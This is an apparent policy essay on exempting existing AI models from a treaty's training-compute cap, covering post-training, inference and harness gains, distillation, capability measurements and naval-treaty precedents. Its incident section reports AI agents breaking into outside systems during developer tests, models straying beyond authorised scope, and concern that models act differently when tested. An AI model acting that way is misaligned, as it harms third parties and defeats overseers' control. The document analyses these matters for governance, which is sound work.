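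Epoch AI expected this pattern to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. The pattern therefore doesn't show that compute no longer matters. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't check that without published estimates.

### How long the exemption would matter

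If research continues freely, the strongest exempt models would probably remain the most capable for one and a half to six years. Systems that speed up AI research could shorten that lead, and it could last considerably longer if research depends heavily on large training runs. Until it ends, newcomers have good reason to complain that they are shut out.

After that, withdrawing the old models would barely reduce the available capability, because anyone with a permitted budget could train a replacement. A slow withdrawal might achieve almost nothing. If g were 16 and a treaty gave owners two years to comply, as the European Union did for its documentation rules, the last exempt model would disappear about three months before a lawful model matched it.

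This weakens the objection that exempting existing models makes a dangerous level of capability permanent. Without limits on research or a cap that keeps falling, new models would reach that level even if the old ones were withdrawn. A critic who thinks the level is already dangerous therefore has to call for those measures as well as withdrawal.

But the same critic has a much stronger case if a treaty does restrict research effectively. New models would remain much less capable than the exempt ones, perhaps for decades, and almost all the capability that worries the critic would come from the exempt models. MIRI's draft, which restricts research and gives the exemption no end date, would create this situation if it worked as intended.

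## Experiments on how much a trained model can be improved without a new large training run

The calculation of when capped models would catch up assumes that an exempt model never changes. But its owner could train it a little further, let it use more computation per answer or build a better harness for it, and the MIRI draft allows all of this within limits. If the gains are large, tests from the cut-off date will understate the capabilities of the models that governments have agreed to leave in use.

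### Gains expressed as training compute

By 2023 researchers had found many ways to improve a finished model, but they had measured them on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on a single scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute a developer would have needed to train an ordinary model as good as the improved one. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance as much as using five times the compute in the original training run would have.

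Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases in which a small, improved model beat a much larger one. They ran no experiments of their own. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This pair outscored a version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the second copy added only about 0.05% to the original training compute, but answering a question then took about 200 times as much compute.

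Most of the methods they surveyed had gains above 5, some had gains above 20, and the extra training was usually cheap.

These gains are mostly narrow. A model that has learned to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and little else, while a larger training run improves nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also concluded that their formula for calculating the gains probably does not hold at extreme values. For a model trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers, they calculated a gain of 5 on a general science test and 1,700 on a hard maths test. When the model also took a majority vote among many answers, the maths figure rose to 1.2 million.

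A gain of 5 to 20 on every kind of task would add 0.27 to 0.50 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The best models have recently improved by that much in six to eleven months. A single method that helps with only some tasks adds less, though developers can combine several.

Most of these methods would also work on new models trained within the cap. If a better way of checking answers improves old and new models as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the date when the new models catch up. But both would be more capable than anyone expected when the treaty was signed.

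### What 10^23 FLOP of post-training can buy

*SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves both a model's harness and its parameters, and tests it on a model that the exemption would cover. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, was trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's cap, according to Scher and colleagues. With a simple harness, it scored 13.5% on LawBench, a test of legal knowledge. Changes to the harness raised the score to 50.0%, and further training raised it to 70.1%. The best earlier result was 45.0%.

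On a task that rewards fast code, harness changes helped very little. The model's program took 12,483 microseconds to run, and the model produced one that took 1,017 only after further training. On a third task, removing noise from data, most of the improvement came from the harness, and training added about a fifth to the score.

The system tuned the model for each task, so the results don't show that the model improved at other tasks. But someone who wants help with one dangerous task doesn't need a generally better model.

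Whether such training fits within MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP per run depends partly on the model's size. The table applies Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the compute required to DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, and to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the model learns from or learns to do | Gain | Share of original compute | FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 | FLOP for the larger model |
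|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a web browser | Over 13 | 0.01% | 3 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | 3 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the first three methods use less than 10^22 FLOP, so anyone could use them without approval. For the larger model, only the web browser stays under the limit. The figures in the last column are probably too high. If a developer uses the same number of examples for both models, the compute needed grows with the number of parameters but not with the length of the original training.

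Reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more heavily than in 2023, is harder to fit within the limit. Scher and colleagues put R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 would have taken about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. The figures for both models are rounded, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 × 10^24. If it is near 10^24, a company that owned DeepSeek-V3 on the cut-off date could not turn it into R1 in one permitted run. It might still be able to do so in ten runs, because the draft does not add successive runs together.

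It is also unclear which operations inspectors would count. In reinforcement learning, the model has to make many attempts at each problem before the developer can adjust its parameters, and the draft classes the whole procedure as training. But a company could have the model write its attempts as ordinary inference, save the successful ones, train on them later, and argue that only the last step was training. Davidson and colleagues describe an early version of this method, in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. The smallest model improved more than it would have with 22 times the original compute, though it had not been trained specifically for coding before. The extra training used 0.04% as much compute as the original run.

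10^23 FLOP is small compared with the compute leading companies use for post-training, and it is about 3% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. It is still a lot for a small group working in secret. The sixteen H100s that may stay unmonitored would need about 73 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, assuming, as MIRI's time estimates do, 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

A group with a downloaded model could therefore carry out the largest permitted post-training run in ten weeks without asking anyone. Memory might be a bigger obstacle than time. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, and a top open model's parameters would take up a terabyte of that, leaving little room for the other data that training requires. Smaller models would be easier to train.

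### More computation for each answer

An owner can also get more from a model by letting it work longer. Developers measure this work in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated cyberattacks, the longer of which was a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. Making this change required no technical skill.

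Using a newer model made a bigger difference than using a larger token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Even if GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from a larger budget, it would have reached only about 2.7 steps, still far below Opus 4.6.

Performance rose by about the same amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor. Going from 100 million to a billion tokens should help about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million, but at ten times the cost. An owner could keep improving results as long as the pattern held and someone was willing to pay for the tokens.

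Results on shorter tests also depended on the token budget. AISI found that about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and a few needed 50 million. On software engineering tests, scores rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to 10 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* also reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, with budgets of up to five million tokens.

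The same model can therefore pass or fail a safety test depending on how much computation the testers use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that low-budget tests may miss more as models advance, because newer models can make better use of extra computation. If a cap exempted existing models, such tests would be most likely to underestimate the last ones finished before the cut-off date.

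Using a lot of computation to answer a question with an old model would probably become cheaper after the treaty took effect, because the MIRI draft lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision. The United States and China may limit annual production to stop a country from stockpiling chips for a sudden breakout, and the agency may restrict how fast chips run so that inspectors can tell inference from training. But the draft doesn't limit how much computation an old model may use per question.

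### Better harnesses and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Changing the harness can have a much larger effect than increasing the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model gets a higher score if it needs fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score with each of two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The parameters were the same, and the higher score cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the lower one.

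ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, keeps its standard harness simple so that it can compare models from different companies. With that harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote between moves. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed earlier parts of a game when the record grew too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness and its reasoning setting at "none". That was 34 points above its best score with the standard harness, achieved at the highest reasoning setting.

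OpenAI had noticed the problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

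OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and already ran them that way in its products, so tests with the standard harness understated what customers could get from them. A treaty agency could also underestimate exempt models if it tested them all with one simple harness to treat companies equally. A model could then perform far better in use than in the test without its owner breaking any rule.

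The comparison is much weaker evidence about general capability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Going from 62.7% to 99.9% on them doesn't make Astra 50% better at medicine or AI research. Comparisons between models also need to use the same harness. TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored with the standard harness, when the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

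The differences are smaller on software engineering tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8%, depending on the harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on a popular test of software repair, the best and worst harnesses were up to 19.4 points apart with the same model, while the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart with the same harness. On this test, a better harness could raise scores nearly as much as several generations of new models.

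Models can now write some of these improvements themselves. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a set of tasks and grouped its failures by cause. They asked the same model to propose small changes to its harness, and kept a change only if it raised scores without lowering them elsewhere. On command-line tasks, GLM-5's score rose from 42.9% to 57.1%, and MiniMax M2.5's from 40.5% to 61.9%. The models never saw records of these particular tasks, and nobody changed their parameters.

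Two features of the experiment probably made the gains look larger. Zhang and colleagues started with a minimal harness, which left plenty to improve. They also used scores on the unseen tasks to decide which changes to keep, so those tasks were not a fully independent test.

Some harness gains may also come from extra inference. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that, with the same budget, automatically improved harnesses do not reliably beat simpler methods such as letting the model try several times. Extra inference can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the better harness used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

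### Passing ability to a new model

Distillation transfers an exempt model's ability to a model that the cap allows. Davidson and colleagues cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model. Its developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large, varied set of questions and explain their reasoning in detail, then trained Orca to imitate about six million of the answers. Orca roughly matched the ChatGPT of the time on a broad range of tests, although training ChatGPT had taken perhaps ten times as much compute.

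Orca would have been legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its pre-training took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft. Learning from the answers took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not need approval, and sixteen H100s could do it in a day and a half at the speed MIRI assumes.

Orca would be illegal if the treaty also counted the compute used to train its teacher models, as Aguirre would. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Adding that would raise Orca's total about 250-fold, to more than twenty times MIRI's cap.

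Checking the teacher's answers can make distillation more effective. In another experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned programming from a larger teacher model's solutions, and its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When a computer first ran the solutions and removed those that failed, the score rose to 38.2%. The filtering accounted for more than half of the total gain and requires no large training run.

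A student may learn only the kinds of task its examples cover. It also needs a stronger model to learn from, so this technique can't improve the largest models, as Davidson and colleagues note. The technique brings smaller, cheaper models closer to the exempt level without raising the highest level available.

This matters for any plan to let companies keep their old models for a few years and withdraw them later. By then, other developers could have trained many student models, which would stay legal if the treaty ignored the teacher's compute. Anyone who had saved many of the teacher's answers could also keep training new students after the company closed access to it.

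### Whether the gains level off

These improvements make theft more serious. According to a 2023 argument, if someone steals a model and its parameters spread widely, nobody can rule out that later methods will make it more dangerous. Training models even slightly larger than the current best would therefore add some risk, though the models might be harmless at the time. Anyone can already apply new methods to R1 and other open-weight models without stealing them. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with developers adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. The exemption could also include a buffer, so that it covers only models well below that level.

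A defender of the exemption can reply that the gains will run out, because additional training, inference and software can only bring out so much from a fixed pre-training run. Some evidence on reinforcement learning supports this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems that a model solves to an S-shaped curve, which has this form:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

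R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99%. A company past that point could gain little more from the same method, however many runs the treaty allowed.

But nobody can be sure where a particular model's ceiling is, or even that a curve that levels off is the right one to use. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two curves to its own training runs, one that levels off and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and both match the observed scores well. The steady rise can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%, but the data don't show when it would stop.

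The evidence on extra inference is mixed. AISI saw no plateau in its simulated attacks up to 100 million tokens. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the philosopher Toby Ord that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns in the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR. That measure has no maximum score, so the slowdown can't come from models running out of questions to get right.

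How much a better harness helps seems to depend on the task. Hu and colleagues found that one elaborate harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software repair by 13.6 points but a stronger model's by only 5.5. When they gave ten models larger and less clearly defined programming jobs, the stronger models were the ones that benefited from a complex harness. Developers may therefore have little left to gain from harnesses on routine repairs but much to gain on long projects, which are more like AI research.

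All of these curves describe existing methods. A new method can start another rise, as happened with the model that picked the best of 100 maths solutions. Later researchers had people mark every step of the reasoning instead of checking only the final answer, and Davidson and colleagues estimated the further gain at about eightfold. Scher and colleagues worry that someone could suddenly invent a much better way to use inference or fine-tuning, because there might be little warning. Their draft restricts research on methods for creating frontier models, but it excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. People would apparently be free to keep looking for better ways to use the exempt models, and they could apply a discovery to every copy within days.

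## What models already in use have done, and what a cap would have exempted at different dates

MIRI judged in late 2025 that existing models were not yet dangerous, but that may not be true of the models that exist when a treaty takes effect. One can see how much the date matters by applying the same exemption to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of November 2025, the month MIRI published its draft, and to autumn 2026.

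METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success. So a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model can do a day of somebody's job.

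OpenAI also rates its own models for cyber risk. It rates a model "High" if the model could develop working attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex intrusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a "Critical" model as one that, with the right tools and access, could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### The same exemption at three dates

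METR (2026) recalculated its older horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. METR had last updated its figures in May, so the file had no figures for the newest models.

| Cut-off date | Strongest models that would have stayed in use | Horizon at 50% success | Developer's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
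| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About 3.5 minutes | None; OpenAI had no scale yet |
| End of November 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours, on METR's earlier tasks | Below High |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours | Not on OpenAI's scale |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Not on OpenAI's scale |
| | GPT-6 Astra | No figure by 6 October | Critical |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | No figure by 6 October | Not on OpenAI's scale |
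| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No figure by 6 October | Not on OpenAI's scale |

Exempting GPT-4 looks safe in hindsight. OpenAI trained it with about twenty times the compute MIRI's cap allows, but it failed at most software tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to it in more than three years.

An exemption for models existing in November 2025 is harder to judge. OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High, but after releasing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that month, it began planning as though each new model could reach that level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. If governments had adopted MIRI's text as soon as it appeared, every OpenAI model they exempted would have been below High, but if they had taken ten months, they would have exempted Astra too.

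Drafters might not even have known Astra's rating when they exempted it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It took another three and a half weeks to reach a conclusion. A treaty that took effect in mid-August would have exempted Astra, at least as it then stood, while OpenAI was still unsure how dangerous it was. Drafters could avoid this by exempting only named models, or only models below a stated level of capability, instead of every model that exists when the treaty takes effect.

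Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Much of the 84-fold increase in the table's time horizons from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was therefore easy to achieve, and the part that matters is the roughly tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 4.9 hours. The next increase, to at least 16 hours, added about half as much difficulty and took Anthropic less than half a year.

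The individual values are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, and could not rule out a cut of 60%. METR also calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. Requiring 80% success reduces the horizon of Opus 4.5 from 4.9 hours to about 49 minutes. None of this changes the order of the three dates, but a drafter could not use the horizons to set a precise limit on what to exempt.

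On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a problem for an exemption based on the claim that people know what existing models can do.

### Incidents during tests

Astra's rating concerns what the model could do. In several incidents in 2026, other models reached outside systems while their developers were testing or training them.

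The best known incident occurred in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that OpenAI's released 5.6 models took part in this and other unauthorised hacks over the summer. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that two released models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and one internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

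The incidents that followed in September involved models that OpenAI was still training and no customer had used. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. OpenAI resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet.

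So released models were involved, but in tests run by their developers rather than in ordinary customer use. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This supports leaving such a model on sale, but the exemption would also let the owner keep running the same model privately with the safeguards off. A treaty that exempts existing models should therefore set conditions for how their owners test them, which the MIRI draft does not do.

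OpenAI later built a test modelled on the incident. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. If a cap had stopped OpenAI from training Astra, customers would have kept the model that behaved worse on this test, which is a drawback of freezing the set of available models at one date.

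But this result doesn't establish that newer models are safer. OpenAI ran the test itself and, according to The Insider, still worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A more capable model can also do more damage on the rare occasions when it breaks the rules.

### Safeguards, harm so far and the benefits of use

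OpenAI released Astra with restrictions that it considers sufficient to minimise the risk of severe harm. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers, separate programs that check requests and actions, may catch some of the attempts that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions at first.

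Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these restrictions may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The restrictions also depend on the owner maintaining them, so they don't protect anyone if the parameters leak or if the model is open-weight.

A defender of the exemption can also point out that nobody has attributed a catastrophe to a deployed model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from automated R&D were low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR had access to confidential data, so its judgment is stronger evidence on this risk than the absence of a disaster.

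The best evidence on biology is a randomised laboratory trial from 2025, in which access to AI gave novices no statistically significant benefit. The trial supports the November 2025 exemption, because participants used models from the middle of that year. It is much weaker support for an exemption in autumn 2026, because there seems to be no comparable result for that year's models. The trial also can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, and it doesn't rule out a small benefit to novices.

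Withdrawing models already in use would also take away benefits people already have. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). The Vanguard USA reports that it found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI used it to prepare patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. That work cost $1.2 million.

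Some security researchers already complain that limits on access put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If governments withdrew closed models but couldn't withdraw open-weight ones, defenders would lose their best tools while attackers kept theirs. But OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, so anyone who stole it would have a dangerous weapon. It scored 48.5% on a test of cyber capability, compared with 42.4% for Astra, and came out about two months after Astra. A September cut-off might have allowed both models if OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further and the extra training stayed within the treaty's limit.

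### Closed models that were held back

The closest test in 2026 of whether governments could withdraw a closed model was the American government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, because people were already using it. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported. Customers never had that model, so this is evidence only that a company will forgo a release under pressure, which is easier than withdrawing a model already in use.

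OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions and offered the rest of the model to ordinary customers, which suggests a middle option between exempting a model and withdrawing it. A treaty could require the same of any exempt model that reached a stated level of risk, and most users would hardly notice. Inspectors could check the restrictions by sending requests to the public service, which is much easier than proving that a company has deleted a model's parameters.

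None of these measures required destroying a model. They show that closing or narrowing access is feasible, at least for one model at a time and with the company's cooperation. They don't show whether a company would stop using the model itself.

### Whether existing models speed up the next ones

Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean the next model will arrive sooner, since people might have finished the same projects just as quickly.

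Anthropic has set itself a separate threshold for speed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point.

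METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and partly because it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully.

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

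The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In its review of the August risk report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

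This is newer than Anthropic's own finding and rests on more data, including results from unreleased models. But there are several reasons to treat the doubling as uncertain:

- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.
- According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
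- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment of it.

In informal polls, employees thought that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. One person's speed on a task is also a poor guide to a whole company's pace, because people have to wait for experiments to finish and for others to decide what to do next.

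Models remain weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle internally with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published comparable figures, so the two findings may both be right.

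### What faster research would do to a cap

If the yearly gain on Ho and colleagues' scale doubled from 0.55 units to 1.10, and more compute still contributed 0.25 units, better methods would contribute 0.85 units a year, up from 0.30. Roughly calculated, better methods would then close the 1.04-unit gap between a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and an exempt model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 1.2 years, instead of 3.5.

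If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, keeping existing models out of research would reduce the contribution of methods to 0.41 units a year and lengthen the wait to about 2.5 years. With Lorica's lower figure of 1.4, the wait would be about two years with AI's help and three without it. In both cases, letting researchers use the exempt models shortens the cap's delay by at least a year.

These numbers are only a rough indication, because they come from applying one company's acceleration to an industry-wide average measured on a different index. They also depend on the research being legal, and much of it would be illegal under MIRI's draft.

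### Whether MIRI's condition has been met

MIRI gives two grounds for controlling inference: a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or it could automate a substantial part of AI development. Nobody has shown that any model meets the first. Astra could do serious harm without its safeguards, but the harm implied by a Critical rating for cyberattacks is some way short of the worldwide catastrophe MIRI has in mind.

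Whether the condition on research has been met depends on what counts as automation. According to CNA, METR cautions that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. If a model has to do the work without people, then, the condition has not been met. But the condition was included because a cap fails if methods improve too quickly, and a model that doubles the pace of human researchers weakens a cap about as much as one that replaces half of them. Judged by that purpose, the condition had probably been met at Anthropic by October 2026. The case is weaker for late 2025, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration then.

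METR's findings also came after Barnett's August 2026 claim that existing systems were neither catastrophically dangerous nor substantially helpful in developing a system that was. Anyone who relies on that claim now has to explain why a doubling of pace is not substantial help, or why METR's estimate is wrong.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration comes from unreleased internal models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and MIRI's draft would exempt all three if it took effect in December 2026. Governments that wanted to protect the cap would need to control how Anthropic's researchers use these models inside the company. Restricting public access would not do that, so the acceleration is not a reason to take Opus 5.5 away from customers.

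## Past limits that left existing weapons, equipment and plants in place

Experiments can show how far people might improve an exempt model, but not whether governments would manage to withdraw it or whether states without one would comply with a cap that exempted it. The best evidence on those last two questions is how people behaved under earlier limits. All six limits in the table restricted something new and left something old in place.

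| Limit | What it restricted | What it left in place | What later removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | New capital ships over 35,000 tons, and each navy's total tonnage | 70 named ships, one of them over 35,000 tons | A scrapping timetable, then war |
| Clean Air Act (1970) | Pollution from new power plants | Most old plants | Stricter rules and cheaper alternatives, decades later |
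| SALT I (1972) | Number of missile launchers | Existing launchers, which could take better missiles | START I, from 1994 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Nuclear tests over 150 kilotons | All existing warheads | Retirement by their owners |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production of ozone-destroying chemicals | Equipment that contained them | Wear |
| American assault weapons ban (1994) | Manufacture and sale of new weapons | Weapons people already owned | Very little before the ban expired |

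### The ships the Washington Treaty spared

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more and larger capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap every capital ship under construction, cut their existing fleets and build no new ones for ten years. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 adopted most of his proposal. The United States had to give up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17.

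Some of these losses were not real. Britain offered to give up four huge ships it had ordered a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, historians agree that Britain formalised the orders only to have something to bargain with, and the Treasury never intended to pay for them. A company that expected a compute cap could do the same by announcing an enormous training run and then cancelling it as a concession.

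The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists by name the ships each navy could keep. The three main powers had to dispose of all their other capital ships. They had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for battle, and another twelve to finish sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target ship.

Article V separately forbids the powers to acquire or build a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons. Only one of the 70 ships on the lists was larger, the British battlecruiser Hood, at 41,200 tons. Britain could keep Hood because the article covers only acquiring and building. The limit on guns applied to old ships too, because no capital ship may "carry" a gun of more than 16 inches. The drafters of a compute cap can likewise forbid either training a model or possessing it.

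Japan's newest battleship, Mutsu, caused more trouble than Hood. Hughes had proposed that each navy keep one recently completed ship: the British Hood, the American Maryland and the Japanese Nagato. Japan also wanted to keep Mutsu, Nagato's sister ship, which schoolchildren had donated money for and which had entered service less than three weeks before the conference opened. In a December 1921 newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, Admiral Kato, Japan's chief delegate, pleads for the ship because of the intense feeling about it in Japan. Hughes answered that if Japan kept Mutsu, the United States and Britain would have to build more ships.

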